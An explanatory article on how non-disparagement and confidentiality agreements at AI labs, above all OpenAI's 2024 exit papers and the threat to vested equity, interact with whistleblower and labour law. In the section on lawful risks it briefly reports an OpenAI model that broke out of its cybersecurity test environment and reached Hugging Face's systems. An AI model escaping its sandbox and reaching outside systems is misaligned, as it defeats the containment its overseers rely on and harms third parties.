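# Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements that silence AI lab employees

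## What these contracts say and what the law already limits

AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, ask employees to sign contracts that restrict what they may say about their work, mainly through two terms. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets. A confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA) forbids them to reveal non-public information, whether or not it reflects badly on the company. Both are common in American business. They have become controversial in AI because some employees believe the systems they build could do serious harm, and outsiders have few ways to learn what happens inside the labs except from employees. The dispute became public in May 2024, over the papers OpenAI gave departing staff.

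### Two kinds of silence

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company and tells a newspaper that "the company neglects safety", without giving figures or naming a project. If she signed a non-disparagement clause, she has broken it even if the statement is true. Truth is a defence to defamation, but a non-disparagement clause is a promise, and people can promise to keep quiet about true things.

Suppose an employee publishes, without comment, an internal test result showing how often a model gives usable help with a cyberattack. He has broken his confidentiality agreement without criticising anyone. Many real warnings would break both the confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, because an accusation of neglect persuades few readers without evidence, and the evidence is usually internal. A confidentiality agreement that covers everything a person learned on the job can also restrict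 criticism almost as much as a non-disparagement agreement, because it leaves very little information the person can use to support a criticism.

A contract from outside the AI industry shows how such terms can be worded. In June 2020 McLaren Macomb, a hospital in Michigan, offered severance agreements to eleven workers it was laying off. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the main law on workers' collective rights, later ruled on the agreements, and its decision, *McLaren Macomb* (2023), reproduces the text. Each worker promised not to disclose anything "of a confidential, privileged, or proprietary nature" learned through the job. Each also promised to make no statement, to the hospital's employees or to the public, that "could disparage or harm the image of" the hospital, its affiliates or the people working for them. Both promises lasted for life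 ("at all times hereafter"). Another paragraph made the agreement itself confidential, so a worker who signed could not tell a reporter or a former colleague what she had signed. The only exceptions were for a spouse, for legal and tax advisers, and for disclosure required by law.

Employees' bargaining position depends on when they are asked to accept these terms. A confidentiality agreement usually comes with the job offer, and the employee signs it to get the job. An exit agreement usually combines a release of legal claims with promises of silence, in return for severance pay. A settlement ends an existing dispute, and the company typically pays for it. An employee settling a claim often has a lawyer and something to trade, while a departing employee may have neither, and by then knows much more about the company than when they were hired. The NLRB observed that employers generally present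 severance agreements on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, when an employee is particularly vulnerable and unlikely to try to change the terms.

A company can dismiss a current employee who breaches the agreement. Against a former employee, the hospital's agreement provided for an injunction (a court order to stop), actual damages, and the hospital's legal costs. Damages from one truthful remark would be hard to prove, so the legal costs could well frighten a person of ordinary means more. Contracts at technology companies can put more at stake, because much of an employee's pay there may be equity. Vested equity is a share in the company that the employee has already earned by working there for the required time, so a contract that makes it depend on silence threatens past pay. Some contracts also send disputes to a private arbitrator. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its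 First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes arbitration clauses agreed to before any dispute as a way for companies to keep disputes out of view.

Often a company doesn't have to do any of this. The NLRB recounted an older case, *Clark Distribution Systems*, in which an employee had signed a severance agreement promising not to assist with claims against his former employer. When a government investigator contacted him, he refused to help because he was afraid of losing his severance pay and being sued by the company.

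### Why companies ask for secrecy

Some of the reasons for confidentiality agreements are hard to argue with. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that didn't require researchers to sign these agreements would weaken its legal position. AI secrets are also unusually easy to take to a rival. It may take only a sentence to explain that one training method works, or that an expensive one failed, and knowing this could save the rival months of work.

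The same portability makes secrecy a matter of security as well as profit. A research insight that helps a competitor can also help a thief or a hostile government, and a detailed account of how a safeguard fails may show people how to get around it. Publishing an internal safety test can therefore do some of the harm the test was meant to prevent, and the person who publishes it will not always be the best judge of that risk.

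Confidentiality also encourages candour, because people write more bluntly about a product's faults when they expect only colleagues to read it. A safety team that expects its messages to appear in a newspaper will put less in writing, and its warnings may become vaguer where they need to be clear.

Non-disparagement clauses have a different justification. A company that pays to settle a dispute wants it to end, and the employee often wants that too, along with a promise that the company will not disparage her to future employers. The company also has difficulty answering an insider's general accusation, because the facts that would rebut it may be confidential.

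These arguments support confidentiality much better than they support non-disparagement. A researcher can say that her former employer neglects safety without revealing a training method or a colleague's private messages. The company's only reasons for silencing her are that it wants to end disputes and finds it awkward to reply. Those reasons may justify a clause negotiated in the settlement of an actual dispute, but they are weak grounds for asking everyone who leaves on ordinary terms to promise never to criticize the company.

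The case of the colleague with the test result is harder. A company can have an honest reason to keep the result confidential even when the public has good reason to want it, and a contract written years earlier cannot settle which should prevail.

### Lawful risks and public warnings

Legislatures have partly addressed that conflict by creating protected disclosures, which are reports that the law shields from retaliation and from contract terms that would forbid them, if certain conditions are met. Two of the conditions cause problems for AI employees. The report must usually concern a breach of the law, and it must usually go to an authority or to someone responsible inside the company.

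The United States has no single whistleblower statute. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. Laws protecting private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is typical. It says an employer may not stop an employee from disclosing information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of a statute or regulation.

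The researcher in the first example meets neither condition. Neglecting safety might not break any law, and a newspaper is not on the list of recipients.

The law may not protect even an employee who raises a concern discreetly. In a recent incident, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body. That employee would have been right and would have gone to the proper audience, but she might not have been able to name, beforehand, a law that the evaluation would break.

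One argument for protecting only disclosures of illegal conduct is that courts know how to decide whether someone broke a rule. Whether a lawful product will prove dangerous is often a forecast on which competent colleagues disagree, and a confidentiality agreement would protect little if every sincere forecast released an employee from it. Sayidali and colleagues reply that "substantial and specific" danger is a workable middle standard, which federal whistleblower law has used for decades and which courts have not interpreted as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Their reply is good for reports to officials but much weaker for public statements.

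The public is often the natural audience for warnings about lawful risks. An agency can open a case when it receives a report of fraud, but it may have no power to act on a report of a dangerous but legal practice. The remedy may be a new law, which requires voters and legislators to know about the problem. AI-specific measures such as California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act deal mainly with the legality half of the gap.

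### California's codes and the Speak Out Act

The constitutional right to free speech gives employees little help because it restrains governments, and these are private contracts. The limits come from statutes and regulations. In securities law, Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and trade-secret law grants immunity for certain confidential disclosures. The more general limits come from employment and civil-rights law, where California's laws matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters there.

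The central provision is section 12964.5 of California's *Government Code*, part of the state's civil-rights law. It bars employers from requiring a non-disparagement agreement to the extent that the agreement denies employees the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. Any clause restricting what an employee may disclose about workplace conditions must also include an exception stating, in substance, that she may still discuss harassment, discrimination "or any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". An agreement that violates these rules is unenforceable.

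The section did not cover exit agreements until 2022, when SB 331, the "Silence No More Act", took effect. Before then, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, it applied to terms that an employer imposed in exchange for a raise or bonus, or as a condition of employment. Departing employees receive neither a raise nor continued employment, so their exit agreements fell outside it. SB 331 added agreements relating to an employee's separation, as the law firm ECJ explains. It also made clear that harassment and discrimination of any form count as unlawful acts.

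According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, section 12964.5 does not apply to a negotiated settlement of a claim that an employee has already filed under the state's civil-rights law. Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure governs many of those settlements. In agreements made since the start of 2019, it voids terms that conceal the facts of certain harassment and discrimination claims. Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about working conditions, although trade secrets and proprietary information stay protected. All these provisions remain in force in 2026.

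These legal limits protect AI employees less than they seem to. A California company may put a lifelong non-disparagement clause into an exit agreement, provided that it includes the carve-out. A former employee who signs may speak about harassment or fraud, but she may say that the company neglects safety only if she has reason to believe the neglect is unlawful. New AI statutes could indirectly widen what she may say. If a law requires a company to follow its published safety plan, the carve-out plausibly covers departures from that plan.

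U.S. Congress' *Speak Out Act*, which became law on 7 December 2022, limits courts' enforcement of non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual assault and sexual harassment. It applies only to clauses agreed before the dispute arose, such as those in a hiring contract. It is therefore unlikely to affect many of the settlements reached in such cases, according to the National Law Review's *New Speak Out Act Voids Predispute Nondisclosure and Nondisparagement Provisions*. The act remains law in 2026. It does not cover warnings about AI systems, but it shows that Congress is willing to override private promises of silence when it thinks the subject is important enough.

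### McLaren Macomb and its uncertain future

The widest general limit on severance terms comes from labour law. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to organise and to act together for "mutual aid or protection", and Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers from interfering with that right. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) notes that even in non-union workplaces, Section 7 protects non-supervisory employees' right to discuss pay, safety, harassment and other working conditions and to try to improve them together.

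The hospital's eleven workers, whose job had mostly been to greet patients and visitors at its surgery centre, all signed the severance agreement. Under two NLRB decisions from 2020, *Baylor* and *IGT*, an employer did not break the law just by offering a severance agreement with sweeping terms; the surrounding circumstances also had to be coercive. The Board overruled both decisions in February 2023. It held that an employer breaks the law by offering an agreement whose terms would restrict employees' rights under the Act, whatever the circumstances and whether or not anyone signs. The majority reasoned that if the rule depended on a signature, employers could freely make unlawful offers and the Board could step in only after an employee had accepted the restrictions.

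The Board objected to the breadth of the non-disparagement clause, which had no end date, did not define disparagement, extended to affiliates and their staff, and would have covered complaints to the media or to another government agency. The Board rejected the confidentiality term because it stopped a worker from revealing even that the agreement contained an unlawful provision. It did not say what a "narrowly tailored" waiver might look like. One member, Marvin Kaplan, dissented from the new standard. He thought an employer that had shown no tendency to violate the Act did nothing wrong by offering language that someone could possibly read as limiting Section 7 rights.

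*McLaren Macomb* covers former employees, so it could help people who leave AI companies, but it has two large gaps. The first concerns who counts as an employee. The NLRB's *Are You Covered?* lists supervisors and independent contractors among those outside the Act. Under the Act, a supervisor is broadly someone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct other workers. An engineer on a safety team is therefore probably covered, but the head of the team probably is not, even though the head is more likely to have been present when the company decided to launch. Outside testers who work as contractors are not covered either.

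The other gap concerns what employees speak about. Section 7 protects statements about their own working conditions, and protects public ones only if they relate to a labour dispute and are not too "disloyal, reckless, or maliciously untrue". A statement that managers punish safety staff who object to a launch has a fair claim to protection, but a warning that a model could help somebody build a weapon has a weak one. An April 2026 ruling illustrates how the Board treats complaints about an organisation's effect on the outside world. An employee of the Korean Resource Center had lost their job after emailing an outside party to object that a planned mural was racially and culturally offensive. The Board upheld the dismissal of the employee's case because the email was not for mutual aid and protection (NLRB, 2026).

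The standard is now in doubt. The hospital appealed, and in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024) the Sixth Circuit enforced the Board's order in full, but on narrower grounds. The court found the offers unlawful even under the 2020 rule because the hospital had laid off the workers and dealt with them directly, bypassing their union. It declined to decide whether the Board had been right to abandon that rule, and noted that it no longer defers to the Board's reading of the Act.

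After the change of administration in Washington, the Board's new prosecutor, acting general counsel William Cowen, rescinded his predecessor's 2023 memorandum on *McLaren Macomb* in February 2025. Such memoranda do not bind the Board, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) explains, and an administrative law judge was still applying the decision in May 2026. The Board itself applied it on 7 April 2026 in *Prime Communications*, unanimously finding another employer's severance terms unlawful. However, two of the three members said that they were following *McLaren Macomb* as existing precedent and would be open to reconsidering it, the NLRB reported.

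In March 2026 a judge ruled against an employer, Valley Radiology, for offering overbroad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms, as described in CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026). The Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the Board to use that case to overrule *McLaren Macomb*. In a memorandum of 26 August, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey told regional offices to keep prosecuting under current law in the meantime. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, Republicans have a new three-to-one majority on the Board. In September that majority reversed its first precedent, as reported in Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

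By late October 2026 the Board had not overruled the severance decision, so an American employer that offered non-supervisory staff a clause as broad as the hospital's was still breaking federal labour law. If the Board returns to the 2020 rule, as Carey has asked, the same offer would ordinarily be lawful, and a departing AI researcher in California would have to rely mainly on the state's carve-out for unlawful acts.

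## OpenAI's exit agreement and the threat to vested equity

For about five years, OpenAI asked people who left with vested equity to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company, and warned them that they could lose the equity if they refused. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice on 17 May 2024 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling systems smarter than people, had resigned that week, and outsiders were wondering why former staff said so little. A second Vox report published the exit documents. OpenAI apologised and dropped most of the terms within days. By then, more than 500 people may have signed, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong.

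### The release

The papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to one departing employee begin with a letter that confirms the resignation and requires anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The units were OpenAI's version of shares and entitled the holder to part of the company's future profits. Business Insider reported a standard package of $300,000 in salary plus about $500,000 a year in units, so for many staff the units made up more than half of their pay.

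A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. In the General Release that came with the letter, the employee gives up every claim arising from the job, known or unknown, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. But the document also contains several paragraphs unrelated to lawsuits.

In paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise has no end date and also protects OpenAI's officers, employees, investors and lawyers. "Defamatory" and "libelous" already cover false statements, so "disparaging" would be redundant unless it also covered opinions and true statements. Some signatories read the clause more narrowly. One, who now works at the evaluation group METR, wrote in a comment on the *Canaries* post that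 it had seemed too absurd for the clause to allow a lawsuit over a true and reasonable remark.

Paragraph 12 adds a confidentiality agreement to the one staff had signed when they joined. It covers trade secrets as well as "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies", and again has no end date. Informed criticism of a safety team would probably involve at least one of these subjects.

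Under paragraph 10, the employee must "now and forever" keep the terms of the agreement secret. She may tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family, but she is liable if one of them tells anyone else. Piper said that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. The paragraph protects the "terms and monetary settlement amount", so a lawyer might argue that she can say "I signed something when I left". But she would disclose a term if she told a listener what they need to know, which is that she has promised not to criticise OpenAI.

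This made silence hard to interpret. A former employee who said nothing about OpenAI might have no complaints or might be bound by an agreement not to criticize it, and a journalist or new employer could not find out which by asking. The *Canaries* post expressed most concern about people who had moved into AI policy and safety testing, some of them at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, where others rely on them to judge OpenAI impartially. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had signed an agreement himself, replied that disparaging companies is rarely part of such jobs and that he would be surprised if many people had felt constrained in their official duties. He still thought it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely.

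Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI establishes a breach, it can recover damages, its legal costs and anything it gave the employee under the agreement, expressly including equity. Employees who signed to avoid the risk of losing their units immediately therefore still risked losing them later if they spoke out. Disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser normally pays the winner's legal fees.

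The release lets the employee give information to any state or federal agency, but she gives up any money that might result. That waiver later featured in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. She may also disclose sexual harassment and exercise labour-law rights that no contract can remove. The release has no exception for talking to a journalist, a member of Congress or a foreign regulator.

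In exchange for all this, paragraph 1 only lets the employee keep the units that had vested by her last day, which she had already earned. It provides no severance pay, whereas the hospital in *McLaren Macomb* offered its workers extra money for their silence.

Parts of the agreement appear to have been copied from another document. Paragraph 11, for example, threatens penalties for breaching a non-competition obligation that appears nowhere in the text. Careless copying may explain some of the harsher wording, but not why OpenAI's staff kept insisting on signatures when departing employees questioned it.

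### Seven days to sign

The letter gave employees sixty days to sign the release, but under paragraph 24 the release became "null and void" if the employee did not sign within seven days. An employee who missed the seven-day deadline would still have had 53 days left under the letter, but no valid release to sign unless OpenAI chose to send a new copy.

Vox reported that when one departing employee asked for another week to review the documents, an OpenAI representative answered that the release required a signature within seven days. In another case Vox reported, an employee asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The representative added that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

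OpenAI's seven-day deadline was probably lawful for employees under 40. Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code gives a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and seven calendar days usually include five business days. But federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider a waiver of age-discrimination claims, and OpenAI's release purported to waive those too. Even for younger employees, a week was very little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a 25-paragraph contract that might determine whether they kept vested equity worth millions of dollars.

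Most people signed. One man, who told Vox that he had encountered a "legal retaliation toolbox", declined and hired a lawyer. The company's new papers no longer mentioned cancelling his units, but warned that if he did not sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Tender offers, organised sales in which staff of a private company may sell their equity, were the only realistic way to turn OpenAI units into cash.

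### Where the power over the units came from

OpenAI's staff held their units in Aestas Management Company, LLC, which held an interest in Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets the rules, which apply to each employee as if the management company were not there. An OpenAI entity, OpenAI GP, L.L.C., had control as the "Manager".

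The resignation letter triggered these rules by declaring the departing employee a "Withdrawn Member", who keeps an economic interest in the units but has no right to vote or inspect the books. The company could then exercise several powers.

| Section | What the company could do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5(c) | Cancel all the units and reclaim past payments on them | No acceptable release within 60 days of leaving |
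| 7.5(d), with 7.3(b) | Cancel the units, backdated to the offending act | After removing a member on certain grounds, including "Cause" or a good-faith finding that keeping the member would be "materially adverse" to the company |
| 7.8(g) | Buy the units back, or force their sale, at "Fair Market Value" | At any time |
| 7.9 | Decide who may sell in a tender offer, how much, when and at what price | In every tender offer |
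| 7.2(a) | Block any other transfer | At any time |

The emails about equity were based on Section 7.5(c), which makes cancellation mandatory. Without a release, the units "shall be cancelled". The section requires a general release of claims but doesn't mention criticism or confidentiality, so an employee who read it on joining would have expected to give up only the right to sue. OpenAI added the restrictions on speech through a later sentence, which requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

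Vox said the next power in the table let OpenAI wipe out the units of anyone it dismissed. The text is narrower, since the company must remove the person on one of the listed grounds. But "materially adverse" is vague enough that a company could try to apply it to a prominent critic. It is unclear whether the company could still "remove" someone who had already resigned.

Some staff also feared that OpenAI could use its buyback power to take their units back for nothing. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that staff who received units had to send the tax authorities a form giving the units' fair market value as $0. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. A zero value on the grant date is also weak evidence of what the units are worth years later, when investors are paying for them, so this was probably the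 least dangerous of the powers. But a former employee who asked the company in late May whether it could buy units back at $0 had received no answer when CNBC reported on 11 June.

Senior executives signed the papers that conveyed the threat to employees. Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023 three times, once for the manager and twice for groups of members. Altman has said that he did not know the exit papers threatened people's equity. Chief executives do sign long documents without reading every section, so his signatures don't disprove this, but they do show that he formally approved the powers on which the threat rested.

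### Units that nobody else can buy

A former OpenAI employee who fell out with the company could not freely sell their units, as a shareholder in a listed company can, because section 7.2(a) required the company's consent to any transfer. They could not rely on dividends either, because the opening page of the Aestas agreement warns that the company "may never make a profit" and may reinvest its cash without any obligation to members. The METR employee reported that OpenAI had also not allowed a donation of units to charity or a gift of them to a colleague.

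The remaining way to sell units was through tender offers, and OpenAI had held only three by June 2024. CNBC found that former employees usually sold months after current ones, and that in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. At those limits, a former employee would need five rounds to sell $10 million of units, and rounds were planned about once a year. People who had joined competitors could not take part in the tender and sold through separate transactions. Sellers also had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

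OpenAI had reasons to handle former employees' share sales separately. Doing so avoided delaying the sale for current employees. OpenAI also explained that the law requires a company to give every seller in a tender offer the same information. The information it gave sellers had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft, which it did not want to share with people working for rivals. These reasons support separate sales for competitors' employees, but they don't explain why a person's right to sell should depend on a promise not to criticise the company.

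OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed. This assurance was weak because the manager decided who was eligible. Later that month, OpenAI promised current and former employees equal access to its annual tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Fortune (2024) described looser rules for the sale held that December.

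Someone excluded from a tender is rich on paper but can't use the money. They can't sell units to pay off a mortgage or to diversify in case the company fails, and the next round may be a year or more away. The sums involved also grew quickly. OpenAI was valued at a little over $80 billion in the spring of 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported talks on a sale of about $6 billion of staff shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

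Being unable to sell their equity worries people even when nobody is threatening them. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing" about his locked-up units, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Someone in that position has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides when he may sell.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

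Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He declined to sign OpenAI's standard release, even though he believed he would lose his vested units as a result.

Kokotajlo explained the decision on LessWrong, where a user called simeon_c had suggested raising money to make up part of the loss. He wrote that the equity was hard to value but had probably been at least 85% of his family's net worth, and that they were doing fine. The equity he put at risk is usually estimated at nearly $2 million, so losing it would have left the family with about $350,000 at most. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he had no particular accusation in mind and wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was also "a bit scared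 of media attention".

Because he had refused to sign the release, its secrecy paragraph did not bind him, and he could say publicly that the release existed and what he thought refusing had cost him. Someone who had signed would have broken the agreement by saying the same. He still could not tell everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

Piper's first report said he had to surrender the money, but he kept his units. After the report appeared, OpenAI promised not to cancel the equity of people who had refused to sign.

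### Would cancellation have survived in court?

OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them. The METR employee had received legal advice that the whole release was unlikely to be enforceable. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, commented on OpenAI's control over when and how people sell their equity, rather than on the threat to take it away. He told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be playing hardball but was "far from the only company to act like this" in the resale of private securities.

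Under a basic rule of contract law, a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return. The case against cancelling the units is that OpenAI gave departing employees nothing new for signing. OpenAI's best reply is that the units were conditional from the start. According to the resignation letter, the employee's original grant agreement already required her to sign a release when she left. On that view, the units were not fully hers until she signed, so letting her keep them was a real benefit.

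That reply is a fairly good defense of the waiver of lawsuits but a poor defense of the silence, because an employee who accepts units on condition that she will one day release her claims has not obviously agreed to lifelong silence. OpenAI could cite its right to a release in an "acceptable" form, but courts generally expect a party with that kind of discretion to use it in good faith. Without that limit, the company could have demanded anything on an employee's last day, including the return of half her units.

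California law would also have helped the employee. OpenAI's release lacks the exception for unlawful conduct that section 12964.5 requires, so the non-disparagement clause was probably unenforceable, at least where it covered statements about workplace conditions. The state also forbids employers from demanding a release in exchange for wages already due, though it is debatable whether units in a separate Delaware company count as wages.

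A court might well have enforced the waiver of claims and struck out the clauses requiring silence. Paragraph 18 of the release would have allowed this, since it preserves the rest of the agreement if one part is invalid. In that case, the safest course for a departing employee would have been to return only a waiver of claims within the sixty days. Someone who signed nothing would have had a weaker case, and few people could have worked that out in a week without a lawyer.

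Exclusion from tender offers would have been harder to challenge legally than cancellation of vested equity, because section 7.9 lets the manager choose who takes part and sets no standard for the choice. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private stock, told CNBC that companies have a lot of latitude as long as the contract provides for it. A lawyer who asked not to be named saw a "plausible argument" that penalising people who had joined competitors was an unlawful restraint on changing jobs, but that argument would not have helped a critic who worked for a university. OpenAI kept most of its leverage over departing employees when it replaced the threat of cancellation with the threat of exclusion.

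### What an unused threat costs

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and nobody has shown this to be false. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how strong that effect is.

*Illustration, with invented odds.* A former employee holds units worth $2 million. She thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she criticised it in public. The expected cost of one critical statement is then

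0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

She might reach 5% by guessing that the company has an even chance of acting and, if it does, a one-in-ten chance of winning. So she can be 90% sure that the law is on her side and still face an expected loss of $100,000 for publishing an opinion piece, before legal fees. She would bear the whole cost, while most of the benefit of her warning would go to other people.

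For many people the real figure would be higher. Someone who hopes to comment on AI for a living might make many statements, and if each carried a separate 5% risk, ten would bring the chance of cancellation to about 40% and the expected cost to about $800,000. The simple calculation also counts every dollar equally, while economists often assume that equal percentage losses hurt equally. On that assumption, a 5% risk of losing 85% of one's wealth is as bad as a certain loss of about 9%, or roughly $213,000 for a family in Kokotajlo's position.

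The probability in this calculation is the employee's own estimate. A record of no cancellations would lower it only if she knew about that record and enough people had tested the threat. If the true risk of cancellation were 5%, 59 people would have to defy the company before the chance of them all keeping their units fell below 5%. The *Canaries* post could name one person who had received the agreement and refused it, Kokotajlo, and three more who had either refused or never received it. OpenAI said that others had left without signing and kept their equity, but it gave no number, and the secrecy paragraph stopped those who had signed from sharing their experiences with anyone. Even Kokotajlo's case showed little at that point, because his sixty days were still running when the company first made its statement.

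Some evidence suggests that the money mattered less than this arithmetic implies. The METR employee wrote that fear of financial penalties never influenced their decisions, and that it had probably not occurred to them that OpenAI could take back the units or block a sale. They felt restrained mainly by ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and a wish to be a neutral expert. Hilton thought enforcement would have made OpenAI look so bad that the contract's effect depended on how bound each person felt. Nobody knows how many signatories held back a criticism because of their units. The threat's effect is clearer at signing, when people asked for time and advice and most of them then gave in.

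OpenAI's representatives told departing employees that not signing the exit agreement could affect their vested equity. If OpenAI did not intend to cancel anyone's equity, it should have told them so then.

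## How OpenAI withdrew the terms in May 2024

The day after Vox first reported the threat, OpenAI promised not to take anyone's vested equity. Five days later, it told former employees that it would not hold most of them to their promises of silence.

### From the first report to the memo

Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI before it had released anyone from the terms. On 17 May, three days after he left, he wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, by Business Insider's Hannah Getahun. Vox's first report, published the same day, suggested that the exit agreement might explain why others had said so little.

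Altman replied on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. He acknowledged that the old exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been there. He wrote that he was embarrassed, adding "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said that a team had been correcting the standard papers for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed.

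This statement did not change the signed contracts. A former employee who wanted to be released from the non-disparagement clause had to write to the chief executive, who might well conclude that she planned to criticise him.

On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published the exit papers and the Aestas agreement, the contract governing staff equity, with the executives' signatures. OpenAI then told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". OpenAI sent the memo to former employees on Thursday 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

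### What the memo changed

In the memo, OpenAI reminded each recipient that it might have told them to sign a release, including a non-disparagement clause, to keep their vested units. It said that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed, which covered people who had refused, such as Kokotajlo. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms in other contracts the recipient had signed. A non-solicitation term forbids a former employee to recruit the company's staff or, in some contracts, to pursue its customers.

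Former employees who compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found that the wording varied. In one version, OpenAI told people who had signed that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to cover the whole document, including the paragraph that kept its terms secret. A man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit and gave him no equity, was released only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Beth Barnes, the former employee now at METR, got a similar release, plus a statement that OpenAI did not intend to enforce such terms in her other documents.

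Unlike a release, which ends an obligation, an assurance of non-enforcement leaves the clause in the signed contract. "Does not intend" is also weak, because a company can change its intentions when it gets new managers or faces a more damaging critic. Barnes pointed out that her agreement said it could be modified only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

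In practice OpenAI would have struggled to enforce the terms after sending these emails. Courts often refuse to let a party enforce a term after it has said that it won't and the other side has acted on that statement. A former employee who relied on the email to criticise OpenAI in June 2024 would have had a good defence, though a weaker one if she had spoken only after the company told her it would enforce the terms after all.

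The email that the man from 2017 received did not lift the term forbidding him to acknowledge the agreement, so he thought he could not tell people that OpenAI had released him. He asked the personnel department for permission to mention it, and the department agreed.

### Mutual agreements and ordinary confidentiality

OpenAI had a fair reason for excluding mutual agreements. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the person leaving, so releasing only that person would have left OpenAI bound by its own promise. A senior employee who had negotiated such a deal might also have wanted to keep it.

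But the people with enough bargaining power to get a mutual agreement were likely the ones who knew most about how the company was run. Piper wrote in the comments that the exception included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. Hilton's "strong guess" was that it covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. So someone who heard in May 2024 that OpenAI had freed its former staff still could not tell whether Sutskever's silence was voluntary.

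The memo also left in place the confidentiality agreements that employees had signed on joining. Barnes thought these agreements already forbade any criticism based on what a person had seen inside the company, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. This is slightly overstated, since a former employee can give a general opinion of her managers without revealing much. But the agreements do explain why the memo left people freer to state their conclusions than their reasons.

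### Equal access to share sales

The memo's promise not to cancel units did not settle who could sell them in a tender offer. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded former employees from these sales or planned to, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not say whether this applied to people who had refused to sign or had criticised OpenAI.

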